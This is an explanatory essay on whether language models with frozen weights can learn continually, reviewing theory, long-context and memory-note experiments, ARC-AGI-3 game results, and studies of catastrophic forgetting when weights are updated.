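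Text carries little information compared with what weights can store. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, so 10,000 tokens can carry about 21 kilobytes, while a billion 16-bit weights take up two gigabytes. This gap doesn't show that fixed weights can't support open-ended learning, because people learn linear algebra from books that would fit in a few megabytes. The answer depends on how much a fixed network can learn from a good explanation of concepts that are new to it, and by Byrnes's own account nobody has run the experiment that would test this.

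His indirect evidence is mixed. He observed that companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, that models fail more often on unusual private code, and that mathematicians had not seen models produce useful new concepts. The computer-checked proofs of autumn 2026, which came after he wrote this, weaken his point about original mathematics. They are not a direct test of his prediction, because the models that produced them had already learned modern mathematics in training.

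Byrnes warns against concluding that language models are stupid or that they cannot possibly scale to superintelligence. He takes no position in the essay on how far today's leading models depend on imitation rather than reinforcement learning. He also doubts that a closed group of language models could invent useful concepts and train them into their own weights, but when a reader challenged him, he replied only that time would tell.

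Some critics also question how much of this kind of learning AI needs. Current models have already learned statistics, computer science and machine learning, and they may automate much of AI research without inventing a field as rich as linear algebra. If so, the practical consequences could be small for some time even if Byrnes is right about open-ended learning.

### A world too big to learn in advance

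Javed and Sutton offer a more general reason why a system should never stop learning. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) quotes their "big world hypothesis", which holds that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. They argue that larger computers will not close the gap, because the world becomes more complex as computers improve. On Sequoia Capital's podcast, Sutton gave the simplest reason to believe the hypothesis, which is that the world contains many other agents. Any agent must therefore rely on severe approximations, and it does best with an approximation tuned to the part of the world it is in.

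A fixed approximation becomes inaccurate when conditions change. Suppose, for example, that a commute takes 20 minutes for half the year and 40 minutes for the other half, and a predictor can store only one number. The best fixed prediction is 30 minutes, which is wrong by ten minutes every day. A predictor that moves halfway towards each day's actual time is wrong by 20 minutes on the first day of a new season, then by ten, then by five, and is almost exactly right within two weeks.

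A fixed rule can do even better if its input includes recent events. "Predict the same as yesterday" is wrong only on the day the season changes. The big world hypothesis gives a good reason to think that part of the system must keep changing, but that part could be the text in a context window.

Javed accepted on the podcast that context can carry part of what a system learns, but said the weights must change too. He gave the example of people who lose proprioception, the internal sense of where their limbs are. At first they cannot walk, and they take two or three years to relearn how by watching their feet, because the brain had relied on the lost sense for decades. A language model's weights also contain assumptions that much of its other learning depends on, and a note in its context saying that one of them no longer holds may not be enough to rebuild that learning.

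Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, put the hypothesis into mathematical form. Their agent is part of its environment, as a machine made of cells in Conway's Game of Life is part of the grid, so the environment always has more capacity than the agent. They propose that the agent maximize a quantity they call interactivity:

interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour given past behaviour)

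K is the length of the shortest program that produces the behaviour. Interactivity is almost zero for an agent that repeats one action forever, because its future is simple, and for one that acts at random, because its past does not help predict its future. If an agent produces 1,000 random digits and later repeats them, K for the repetition is about 3,300 bits without the past and very small with it, so interactivity is high.

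No program can compute K in general, so Lewandowski and colleagues use prediction errors instead. They compare a predictor that keeps learning with a copy that has stopped learning, and score the agent by how much larger the stopped copy's errors are. They prove that an agent seeking to maximize this score is limited by its capacity, and that if it stops learning, it does worse than it could.

The second half of that theorem is nearly true by construction, because a predictor that stops learning is identical to the frozen copy and so scores zero. The theorem does not show that an agent with an ordinary goal, such as diagnosing illnesses, must keep changing its weights.

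*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with a rival, the "platonic representation hypothesis" of Huh and colleagues, according to which larger models trained on more tasks converge on the same representation of reality. If that is right, an agent trained on a wide enough range of simulated worlds should be able to act in the real one without further learning. Even then, it would need up-to-date facts, as a taxi network with a perfect map would.

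### A theorem about networks of limited size

Chen, Liang and Lin argue in *Transformer-Based Large Language Models Are Not General Learners* from circuit complexity, the study of how large and deep a circuit must be to compute something. They treat a language model as a universal circuit, one that should carry out whatever operation its input describes. They prove that a transformer whose size is polynomial in n cannot perform all the basic operations on inputs whose length is polynomial in log n. They also prove that if the number of layers is constant and the numerical precision grows only with log n, the transformer cannot faithfully execute prompts of complexity n.

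We can show by counting that some limit of the first kind must exist. Suppose n is 1,000, so that log n is about 10 (in base 2), and each input is (log n)², or about 100, bits long. An arbitrary yes-or-no rule must give an answer for each of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 10³⁰. A network with n³, or one billion, weights is far too small to represent every such rule.

A limit based on size applies to any finite learner. Updating the weights would let a network replace one set of rules with another, but not hold more rules at once, and the same is true of a brain. Chen and colleagues see a need for architectures beyond transformers, but a new architecture of the same size would have the same limit.

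Their second result depends on the number of layers, so it supports Byrnes's point about a single forward pass. It is less limiting for a model that writes down intermediate results, because each extra token adds another pass through all the layers. Chen and colleagues also prove that a transformer of this kind can memorize a polynomial number of examples, which they suggest may partly explain why language models do well in practice.

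### Gradient descent inside a forward pass

A network with fixed weights can still carry out a learning procedure. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed this for linear regression, which means fitting a straight-line rule to examples. The paper used a simplified form of attention, the part of a transformer that lets each token draw information from others.

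Suppose that the context contains two examples, x = 1 with y = 2 and x = 2 with y = 4, and asks for y when x = 3. The rule is y = 2x, so the answer is 6. A learner that starts from y = 0 and takes one step of gradient descent with step size η predicts

(η / N) × Σ yᵢ × (xᵢ × x)

where N is the number of examples. With η at 0.2, this gives 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 3. An attention layer can do the same calculation. It compares the question with each example, which gives the products xᵢ × x, and uses the results to weight the answers yᵢ.

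The layer also replaces the original answers, 2 and 4, with the remaining errors, 1 and 2. A second layer repeats the calculation on these errors and adds 1.5, which brings the prediction to 4.5. A third layer brings it to 5.25. The prediction gets closer to 6 with every layer, as it would if a training program were updating a weight, but here only the activations change.

Besides showing that suitable weights exist, von Oswald and colleagues trained one-layer networks on random regression problems. These networks' predictions matched one step of gradient descent almost perfectly. Networks with several layers learned to improve on plain gradient descent by adjusting for the shape of the error surface.

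This shows that something worth calling learning can happen while weights are fixed. Byrnes himself cites the paper as his reason for thinking that models might match what people learn in a minute. But each layer in this construction performs about one step, so 100 layers give about 100 steps in a forward pass, compared with the million in his thought experiment. Von Oswald and colleagues also expect their simplified networks to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

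Their extension to curved relationships shows another limit. The transformer fits a linear rule to features that other layers have computed. The examples in the context determine how the network combines those features, but the fixed weights determine how the features are computed. A learner can do a lot by combining existing features in new ways, but this falls short of the learning Byrnes has in mind, in which new concepts keep building on earlier ones.

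### Whether a transformer has learned how to learn

In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) had already tried something close to Byrnes's first thought experiment. They recorded the training histories of reinforcement learning agents, from their first attempts to competent play, and trained a transformer to predict each action from the history before it. With its weights frozen, the transformer got better at new tasks as its context filled with its own attempts. Laskin and colleagues concluded that it had learned the reinforcement learning algorithm itself.

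*Caution when interpreting DeepMind's In-context RL paper*, a critique of the work, suggests a simpler explanation, that the transformer may have learned only to return to where it last received a reward. In one set of tasks, the agent searches a dark nine-by-nine room for a goal that stays in the same place from one attempt to the next. The "new" tasks differed from the training tasks only in which of the 81 squares held the goal. The agent could wander at random until it found the goal, then go back there on later attempts. A transformer that had learned this trick would look as if it were learning, but the trick would be useless for any other kind of problem.

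Laskin and colleagues also trained transformers on expert play alone, and these did badly on new tasks. The critique argues that this need not mean the learning histories taught something deeper, because experts always reach the goal, so their records contain no examples of what to do after a failure. Its author would be impressed if an agent trained only on dark rooms learned from its context to collect keys and unlock boxes.

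Byrnes is reluctant to take the original result at face value, and he distinguishes between learning a solution from a teacher and learning how to learn. Someone might watch a friend take 20 attempts to find the weak point of a video game opponent, and then win on their own second try. That person has learned how to beat that opponent, but perhaps nothing about how to tackle the next one.

He suggests a test that would distinguish the two. Researchers would stop recording the teacher well before it finished improving, train the transformer on the shortened histories, and see whether it surpassed everything in them, as the teacher would have done. Byrnes says he has read three papers on such methods and found no result of this kind. Three papers are a small sample, and even if small transformers failed the test, large ones might pass. Still, the experiment by Laskin and colleagues is weak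 evidence of open-ended learning.

### A frozen model as a general-purpose computer

The most general reply to Byrnes comes from the theory of computation. A system is computationally universal if it can run any program, given enough time and memory. Learning algorithms are programs, so a universal system can run them.

*Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2023) showed that a language model with an external memory is computationally universal. The result relied on outside code to interpret the model's output, so one could argue that the code did part of the computing. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) removed both the external memory and the interpreting code.

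The method treats the text as a queue. The model reads a few symbols at the front and adds its output to the end, and then the window moves forward by one symbol. In a toy version, the model writes 1 when it reads 0 and writes 0 when it reads 1. Starting from 0110, the queue becomes 1101, then 1010, then 0100, then 1001. After four steps, the model has flipped every digit while reading only one at a time.

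Schuurmans and colleagues proved that 2,027 rules of this general kind, using 262 symbols, can simulate a universal Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. They then wrote one prompt that made Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro apply every rule correctly. The model's weights never changed, and its output was deterministic because it always chose the most likely token.

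In this set-up, the language model's output may go to the end of a queue much longer than the context window, rather than directly after the text it has just read, as in a chatbot. The queue serves as the memory and can grow without limit. The model still determines everything that is written.

If "cannot in principle" means that no system with frozen weights could run an open-ended learning process, the claim is false. Someone could encode a deep Q network and its update rule as a string of symbols, and the frozen model could run all million updates by following its 2,027 rules. Byrnes accepts this but calls it a trivial sense in which a language model can do anything, because the model would follow rules without understanding the program it was running.

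### The cost of writing out a training step

Running a learning algorithm this way would be extremely slow. A common rule of thumb is that training on one token takes about six arithmetic operations per weight, two to run the network forwards and four to work out how to change it. For a network with a billion weights, that is 6 billion operations. If a language model wrote out one operation per token at 100 tokens a second, training the network on one token would take 60 million seconds, or about two years.

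A chip that performs 100 trillion operations a second could do the same arithmetic in 60 microseconds. The language model would still need a week even if it were 100 times faster. In practice it would take longer than that, because a machine built from simple rewriting rules needs many steps for one multiplication.

The network in the Breakout example could be much smaller, but even with a million weights, writing out one update on one example would take nearly 17 hours, and a million updates would take about 1,900 years.

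The proof of universality therefore does not answer the practical objection. But the calculation counts only against copying a learning algorithm operation by operation. A student who reads that a matrix can represent a rotation does not calculate what each of her neurons will do, and a well-chosen sentence may save a prepared reader thousands of small adjustments. Byrnes's linear algebra experiment would test whether a frozen network can gain as much from a sentence about concepts that are new to it.

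### When the model runs the training code

An AI agent with access to a computer has a much faster option, which is to write a training program and run it on an ordinary chip. Suppose a factory asks an agent to spot cracked bolts. The agent collects photographs, trains a small image classifier, and retrains it each night on the mistakes that inspectors report. After a year, the whole system is much better at finding cracks, even though the language model's weights have not changed.

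By any definition based on results, this system learns continually. Byrnes has considered such retraining loops and argues that the learning lies in the code that gathers data and updates the weights, not in anything the language model acquired by imitation. He is right, and the distinction protects his claim about imitation. But it makes no practical difference to the factory, because the agent chose the data, wrote the code and decided when to run it.

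The division of labour does matter when the task calls for new concepts. The classifier may detect a pattern in the metal that no engineer has named, but the agent receives only the label "cracked" or "sound" and cannot reason about the pattern. The agent also has to determine that there is something to learn, what data to collect and how to tell whether training has worked. Those judgements depend on its fixed weights and what it can understand from its context. If it lacks the concepts to identify what needs to be learned, it may never start the right training run.

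The agent could also train a copy of itself and let the copy take over. The system would then no longer have frozen weights, and Byrnes's essay leaves that case open.

### How the results bear on "cannot in principle"

Most of these results concern the frozen system, and none bears on the claim about the weights alone, which is true by definition. Only Chen and colleagues make a claim about a whole family of models, and it covers transformers rather than all autoregressive models.

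| Argument or result | Reading it concerns | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's Breakout example | Frozen system | A practical case against copying a long learning process, without a proof |
| Byrnes's textbook example | Frozen system | A prediction that nobody has tested |
| Big world hypothesis | Frozen system, if its context cannot keep up | A reason for something to keep changing, though not necessarily the weights |
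| Lewandowski and colleagues | Any agent that stops learning | Stopping is costly for an agent that seeks interactivity |
| Chen and colleagues | Transformers as a family | Limits on size and depth that weight updates would not remove |
| von Oswald and colleagues | Frozen system | Fixed weights can carry out a few steps of learning |
| Laskin and colleagues | Frozen system | Improvement on new but nearly identical tasks |
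| Schuurmans and colleagues | Frozen system | Strict impossibility is false, given unlimited time and memory |
| Agent that runs training code | Frozen system with tools | The whole system can learn while the language model stays the same |

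## Learning through long contexts and external memory

A simpler way to let a frozen model learn on the job is to give it a record of its earlier work. If the model could read everything that had happened since it started the job, including its mistakes and other people's corrections, it might act like an experienced employee even though its weights hadn't changed. Amodei suggests for this reason that longer context windows might be enough for continual learning.

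### How much text a job produces

Someone who takes in 30,000 tokens of text a day (about 22,000 words) takes in 15 million tokens in 500 days, by which time most people know their job well. Fitting all that text into a context window would require one roughly ten times as long as the windows of one to two million tokens that several companies offered in January 2026.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gets a larger figure by counting thoughts as well as reading. It assumes a person thinks at the speed of speech for six hours a day, which adds 60,000 tokens to the 30,000 from reading. Rounded up, the total is about 35 million tokens a year.

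Both estimates assume that text captures everything worth remembering. At 250 tokens per image and two images a second, a million tokens hold about half an hour of video of a computer screen. Recording 500 eight-hour days this way would take 7.2 billion tokens, 480 times the text-only figure. Amodei's suggestion is therefore much more plausible for jobs whose lessons can be written down.

Epoch AI found that context windows were growing about thirtyfold a year. At that rate, a window of one million tokens would grow to 15 million in ten months and ten billion in under three years. The obstacle is cost, because a standard transformer compares every token with all the tokens before it. Reading a text 15 times as long therefore takes about 225 times as many comparisons. Google DeepMind had a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a window of ten million tokens but did not release it because it was too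 expensive to run.

A model may also fail to use its context window well. Epoch AI cites Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a small vending machine business. Models sometimes went off course and lost large sums well before their windows were full. Chatbot users see something similar when a model keeps returning to its earlier mistakes and they have to start a new chat. Sinha and colleagues measured the same tendency in their running-total task and found that reinforcement learning could remove it.

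Epoch AI expects more reinforcement learning to help here too. It also suggests a model could use idle time to review recent experience and rewrite it in a more useful form. But training a model on tasks that last for weeks means waiting weeks for the result of each experiment, which would slow the research.

### From experience to a note and back

An agent can store much less text by writing short notes instead of keeping everything. Ten notes a day of 50 tokens each come to 250,000 tokens in 500 days, which would fit in some existing context windows. But several steps have to succeed before a lesson does any good. Suppose an agent works for a bank whose policy is to offer a fee waiver before closing an account.

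1. **Act.** A customer complains about the monthly fee and asks to close her account. The agent closes it.
2. **Receive feedback.** A supervisor marks the case as wrong, but may not explain what the agent should have done.
3. **Write a lesson.** The agent writes, "If a customer wants to leave because of fees, offer a waiver first." It could also have drawn the wrong lesson, for example that it had forgotten to ask for a signature.
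4. **Store it.** Software files the note and may merge it with a similar one, which can remove the detail that made the two cases different.
5. **Retrieve it.** A month later another customer says he is sick of being charged. The agent has to think of searching its memory, and the search has to connect his words with a note about fees.
6. **Act again.** The agent offers the waiver. It might also offer one to a widow who mentions the fee while closing her late husband's account, where the rule does not apply.

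If each of the five steps after the first mistake works 90% of the time, the whole cycle works only 59% of the time. But the agent can repeat the cycle after each new failure, which gives it another chance to write a better note.

### An experiment with bank customers

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) measured how well such a cycle works. Its three authors work for The Memory Company, which sells Spark, the memory system they tested. They have released their data and test software, so others can check the results.

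The experiment used 97 banking tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played the customers, each with a hidden goal. The agent had to find the bank's rules by searching about 700 policy documents. A task counted as solved only if the bank's database ended up in exactly the right state. Leading models had solved only about 25% of these tasks, or about 40% when the relevant documents were placed in the prompt.

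The agent attempted each of the 97 tasks four times, and it attempted every task once before repeating any. Tablan and colleagues compared three conditions.

- **No memory.** The agent could search the policy documents but kept nothing from one attempt to the next.
- **Verdict.** After each conversation the agent learned only whether it had succeeded. If it had failed, it could write down what to avoid but was not allowed to guess the right answer.
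- **Correction.** After a failure the agent also received the correct sequence of actions, as an employee might when an expert reviews a case.

In the two memory conditions, the agent wrote its notes as rules of the form "when this situation arises, then do this". It could save them only after a conversation ended and it received feedback, which kept it from storing mistakes it was confident about. The experiment tested Mistral Large, an open-weight model, in all three conditions. To save money, it omitted the verdict condition for Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model.

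| Model and condition | Success per attempt | Tasks solved at least once | Chance of repeating a success on the next attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, no memory | 6.4% | 13 | 61% |
| Mistral Large, verdict | 10.3% | 16 | 88% |
| Mistral Large, correction | 17.0% | 32 | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no memory | 24.8% | 40 | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, correction | 39.7% | 62 | 83% |

Mistral Large's success rate rose to 1.6 times the no-memory rate with verdicts alone and 2.6 times with corrections. The gains appeared only after the first attempt, as expected if the notes caused them. With corrections, Mistral Large solved nine tasks on its first attempt and 23 on its fourth, while Claude Sonnet 5 went from 26 to 48. The effect of verdicts alone is less certain, with a 95% interval of 0.8 to 7.2 percentage points for the gain. Each condition was run only once.

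The agent was tested on tasks whose answers it had already seen, which could explain its improvement. Tablan and colleagues argue that it still had to recognise the situation before it could apply a rule, because the simulated customer behaved differently each time. They also gave each model the other's finished notes. Mistral Large rose from 6.4% to 28.9% with Claude's notes, and Claude rose from 24.8% to 31.4% with Mistral's.

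These replies show that the notes were more than recordings of one conversation, but the first attempts suggest that the notes did not help with new tasks. When the agent reached the later tasks in the first round, its memory already held lessons from most of the others, yet it did no better on first attempts than an agent without memory. Tablan and colleagues think this is because each task depends on a separate rule. They may be right, but the experiment still provides no evidence that lessons carry over from one kind of task to another.

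The agents also often failed after being told the answer. Mistral Large got 74 of the 97 tasks wrong on its fourth attempt, and the task-by-task results show that it had received the correct actions for all 74 after an earlier failure. Claude Sonnet 5 failed 49 on its fourth attempt, nearly all after a correction. Models also failed most tasks when they were given the right documents, so a lack of knowledge was evidently not the only problem.

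Better notes might improve a model's performance. Mistral Large did better with Claude's notes than with its own, even on its fourth attempt, when it had notes from three earlier rounds. Claude had solved many more of the tasks while writing its notes, so it had more successes to record.

Learning of this kind does little to improve the strictest measure of reliability, the share of tasks solved on all four attempts. Mistral Large's share was 3.1% in every condition, because a task that the agent fails once and then learns to solve still counts as a failure. At a bank, the first customer with each problem still gets the wrong result. Real feedback would also be worse than in the experiment, where every verdict and correction was accurate and immediate.

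### Compaction

An agent that works for hours on one task fills its context window before it finishes. Software can delete the oldest text outright, or it can use compaction, in which the model summarises the conversation so far and the software replaces the old text with the summary. A million tokens might shrink to 5,000, and the model has to choose what to keep before it knows what it will need.

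The reasons for a change are easily lost in compaction. In a June 2025 essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel described how he and Claude Code worked hard to find a way to make a program faster. After compaction, Claude Code would often undo the improvement, because the summary left out the reason for it and the code looked like something to tidy up.

Tablan and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zahn and Chana in which compaction lost 60% of the facts in a model's context. Restrictions on the model's behaviour also disappeared without warning. If an agent lost 60% of its facts at random every time it compacted, it would have 6% left after three rounds. A good summary does better than random loss because it can keep what matters for the task. A recent series of tests with video games shows that how much better depends on the model.

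### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal, build a model of how the game behaves and plan ahead (Chollet, 2026). The games involve no language or specialist knowledge, so a model can't have read the answers in a textbook. People can solve all of the games, but the leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026.

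In May, ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 test, examined 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 (which scored 0.43%) and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 (0.18%). *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a common failure in which a model correctly identified what a single action did but misunderstood the game as a whole.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low scores of the company's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, partly to memory problems. The official test software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and cut off the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and some brief remarks but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn.

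OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and used compaction instead of cutting off old messages. The model's score on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote only a sixth as much text, according to IT之家's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026). The weights were the same in both tests. ARC Prize responded that its official scores use one standard set-up so that companies can be compared fairly, The Decoder reported.

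ARC Prize has since tested models in two set-ups. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other, it keeps its reasoning from one move to the next and compacts long conversations. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize) reports GPT-6 Astra's September results, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports newer ones from December. The table gives each model's best score.

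| Model | Notes only | Reasoning kept, with compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score with notes only, at 81.2%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists it at 97.72%, but gives one score per model and does not name the set-up.

A model with frozen weights can now learn a game's rules by playing, starting with no information about the game, and it needs less practice than people do. When it kept its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI systems even after the systems could finish the games. The results also count against Sutton's claim that a language model doesn't adjust when something unexpected happens, because GPT-6 Astra adjusted constantly, although only in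 its context.

The gap between the two columns gives a rough idea of how much a model loses when it has to rely on notes. It was widest for GPT-6 Astra at the "low" reasoning setting, where the model scored 17.5% with notes only and 98.0% when it kept its reasoning. This is better evidence that models' notes sometimes leave out what they need than that text cannot express what they have learned. The reasoning the model kept was its own earlier thinking about the game, and the summaries made by compaction were evidently good enough for it to finish nearly every level.

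GPT-6 Astra's notes were already quite sophisticated, with a shorthand it invented for each game. One entry, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", records the turn, the player's position, what the player is carrying and the direction the player is facing. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote small programs for a maze game, including one to find a route, one to predict the guards' movements and one to check its predictions against what happened.

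Smaller systems can also do much of this. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on an open-weight model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and run without internet access on a single graphics card. The agent tests its guesses with a few moves at a time. It saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files that remain available when its context window is replaced. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, with no weights trained on the test games.

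Another approach is to keep a complete record, which avoids having to decide in advance what matters. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and colleagues won first place for papers in the 2026 ARC Prize with a system that saves everything the model saw and did and lets the model search it with code. An agent that has forgotten why it ruled something out can look up the reason, but only if it realises there is something to look for.

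The games are much more controlled than most jobs, because the same action always has the same effect, every game has a definite goal, and a player can experiment without harming anyone. ARC Prize acknowledges this and does not regard a perfect score as proof of general intelligence. Each game is also short, so the test doesn't show whether a model could keep building for a year on what it had learned.

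### Skills that are hard to write down

Patel's essay contains the best-known argument against learning from notes. He asks readers to imagine teaching the saxophone to a series of students. The first student tries to play, makes a mistake and has to leave. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student, who has never touched a saxophone, reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. No student will learn to play this way, however good the notes become. Patel thinks users teach language models the same way when they keep refining a prompt.

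He based this on more than a hundred hours of trying to use models for his podcast. They could tidy up transcripts and choose clips to promote an episode, but he rated the work five out of ten, and it didn't improve as a human editor's would. When he wrote an essay with a model, the first few paragraphs it produced were bad. After he rewrote several, it began to make good suggestions, but nothing it had picked up about his preferences carried over to the next session.

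This last example is weaker than the saxophone example. The weights did not change during the session, so everything the model had learned about Patel's taste came from the text in its context window. If he had saved the bad paragraphs and his rewrites and pasted them into the next session, the model would have been as helpful as before. A frozen model can always recover what it learned from a context if someone keeps the context. It loses something only when the record is so long that it must be summarised or searched.

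The saxophone argument is stronger because the student starts without the skill. Playing takes control of the breath and fingers, which comes from practice, and reading about it doesn't help much. But a professional saxophonist who joins a new band could find one page about which solos to shorten and how the bandleader likes the endings very useful. Notes work well when the reader already has the underlying skill, and language models have a great many skills from training.

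In a reply to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt questioned how often a failure to learn on the job holds models back. At the time, AI agents did worse at software engineering than people who had only three hours for a task. People learn little on the job in three hours, so the agents must have been failing for other reasons. He accepted that a failure to learn could be the main obstacle in work like Patel's.

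Facts, rules and procedures are the easiest things to pass on in notes. A new price or a changed policy means the same thing to any model that understands the words, which is why Claude's rules were useful to Mistral Large. Saving a procedure as a program, as Frieder's agent does, can be even safer, because a program runs the same way each time and doesn't depend on the model interpreting it correctly. But the banking experiment shows that an agent with the right rule may still fail to find it or follow it.

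It is more doubtful that models can learn perceptual skills this way. Patel describes a biologist whose work includes looking at slides and deciding whether a dot is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only resembles one. An AI researcher told her this was a textbook problem and a model could easily be trained to do it. Patel answered that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that it isn't worth building a training programme for every such small task. A person learns to do it after a colleague points out a few examples.

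A written description such as "macrophages look rounder" would probably not help a model much, but the model could save labelled pictures and look at them again before each decision. Epoch AI points out that tokens can represent images and sound as well as text, so memory need not consist of sentences. A model could also store the lists of numbers it computes as it reads. These numbers could be trained directly to hold more than a summary could, while the network's weights stay fixed.

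Saved pictures will help only if the model can tell them apart. A model that represents two kinds of cell almost identically will confuse them however many examples it has. Kelly and colleagues also found, using their easy questions, that perception was the main weakness. For now, there is good reason to doubt that notes can teach a model to see something it misses.

New concepts are the other doubtful case, and nobody has run Byrnes's experiment with the unread textbook. The ARC-AGI-3 results are the closest substitute, but the games are built from ideas the models already had, such as objects, positions and obstacles. GPT-6 Astra's shorthand was new, but it stood for familiar things like coordinates and lengths. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, and Faisal reports that it will test whether AI systems can come up with new ideas rather than apply known ones.

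## Updating the weights: forgetting and loss of plasticity

Changing a model's weights might teach it things that notes cannot, such as how to tell apart two kinds of cell it represents almost identically. The obvious method is to keep running the training algorithm after deployment, with each new experience as a training example. Done naively, this damages what the model already knows (catastrophic forgetting). Eventually, it can also make the model worse at learning anything new (loss of plasticity).

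### Why learning one thing can erase another

A network uses the same weights for everything it knows, so a change that helps with one example can hurt another. Suppose a network already handles example A and now trains on example B. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of its losses on the two examples. A training step of size η changes the weights by −η × g_B, which changes the loss on A by about

−η × (g_A · g_B)

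The dot product g_A · g_B multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If it is positive, training on B also lowers the loss on A. If it is close to zero, the loss on A hardly changes, and if it is negative, the loss on A rises.

Forgetting can occur even in a network with only two weights, whose output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. With weights (1, 0), the network correctly outputs 1 for example A, the input (1, 1). Example B is the input (1, 0) with a target of 0. Because B's second input is zero, training on B leaves w₂ unchanged and lowers w₁ until the weights are (0, 0). The network now gets B right, but it outputs 0 for A instead of 1.

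At the first step, A's gradient is zero because the network fits A perfectly. Once w₁ has fallen a little, a gradient step on A would raise it again, while a step on B would lower it further, so the dot product of the two gradients is negative.

The weights (0, 1) would have fitted both examples, so the network had enough capacity. In this case the training procedure caused the forgetting, because it trained on B without A, and B provides no signal that w₂ should rise. If the developer had kept A and alternated between the two examples, training would have reached (0, 1).

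Mixing old data with new is a dependable but expensive remedy for forgetting. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) say in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* that developers with a lot of new data most often discard the old network and train another from scratch on all the data. For a large language model, this can cost millions of dollars. A continual learner needs to keep its old knowledge without retraining on all the old data.

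### Twenty invented facts

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, tested the simplest kind of continual learning. They invented facts, such as "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C", and trained Alibaba's Qwen3 on twenty of them, one at a time, without resetting the weights in between. Most experiments used a four-billion-parameter version.

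The researchers then asked new questions without putting the fact in the prompt. Some asked for the fact itself. Others required the model to use it, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. (It would not, because the cold would melt it.)

One experiment compared training on the same statement of a fact, repeated in two formats, with training on 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences of the fact and contrasts with common knowledge. Immediately after training on the repeated statement, models could often recite the fact but not use it. They scored 26 to 28 percentage points higher when the grader accepted any answer containing the fact than when it required the right conclusion. Varied examples cut this gap to three or four points. Training eight times as long on the repeated statement did not consistently improve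 scores on questions that required using the fact.

O'Neill and colleagues also tried distillation, which trains a student model to match a teacher model's predictions. The teacher was a copy of the model with the fact in its prompt, and the student's prompt left the fact out. The student trained on answers written either by the teacher or by the student itself. After training the models on all twenty facts, the researchers tested them on the first 19, using the strict grading.

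| Training method | Correct answers about earlier facts |
|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 1% |
| Distillation on the teacher's answers | 13% |
| Distillation on the student's own answers | 27% or 31%, depending on the loss |
| Varied examples | 46% |

A second set of invented facts gave a similar contrast, with 2.9% for repeated statements and 36.8% for varied examples.

How well the model remembered a fact depended mostly on its later training. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on one fact and then on ten more, choosing the kind of data independently for each stage.

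| Training on the original fact | Ten later facts repeated | Ten later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Varied examples for the later facts raised the score on the original fact by an average of 37.6 points, while varied examples for the original fact made no clear difference. This is a problem for a system that keeps learning while in use, because later training without varied examples can make it forget a fact even if it first learned that fact from varied ones.

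The forgotten facts had left traces. In 54 cases, the model failed every question about a fact it had learned from repeated statements. Yet in the median case, its log-probability for a sentence stating that fact kept 69% of the increase from training. About the same share of its wrong answers contained material from a fact it had learned later. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that the model had lost access to the old facts more than it had erased them. They acknowledge that this evidence is indirect, and they did not show that the facts were recoverable.

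They also did not control how far each update moved the weights. Training on one repeated sentence changed the weights more than the same number of steps on varied examples, so smaller changes may explain part of the advantage. O-LoRA, a technique that pushes each update into directions earlier updates did not use, made little difference. Scores on questions that required using earlier facts were 46.7% with O-LoRA and 44.4% without it.

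After the model learned twenty invented facts from varied examples, its average score on 100 questions covering mathematics, general knowledge and following a format also fell, from 81% to 62%. The original model answered 91% of questions correctly under the more lenient grading when the relevant fact was in its prompt. For isolated facts like these, a note in external memory works far better than changing the weights in this way.

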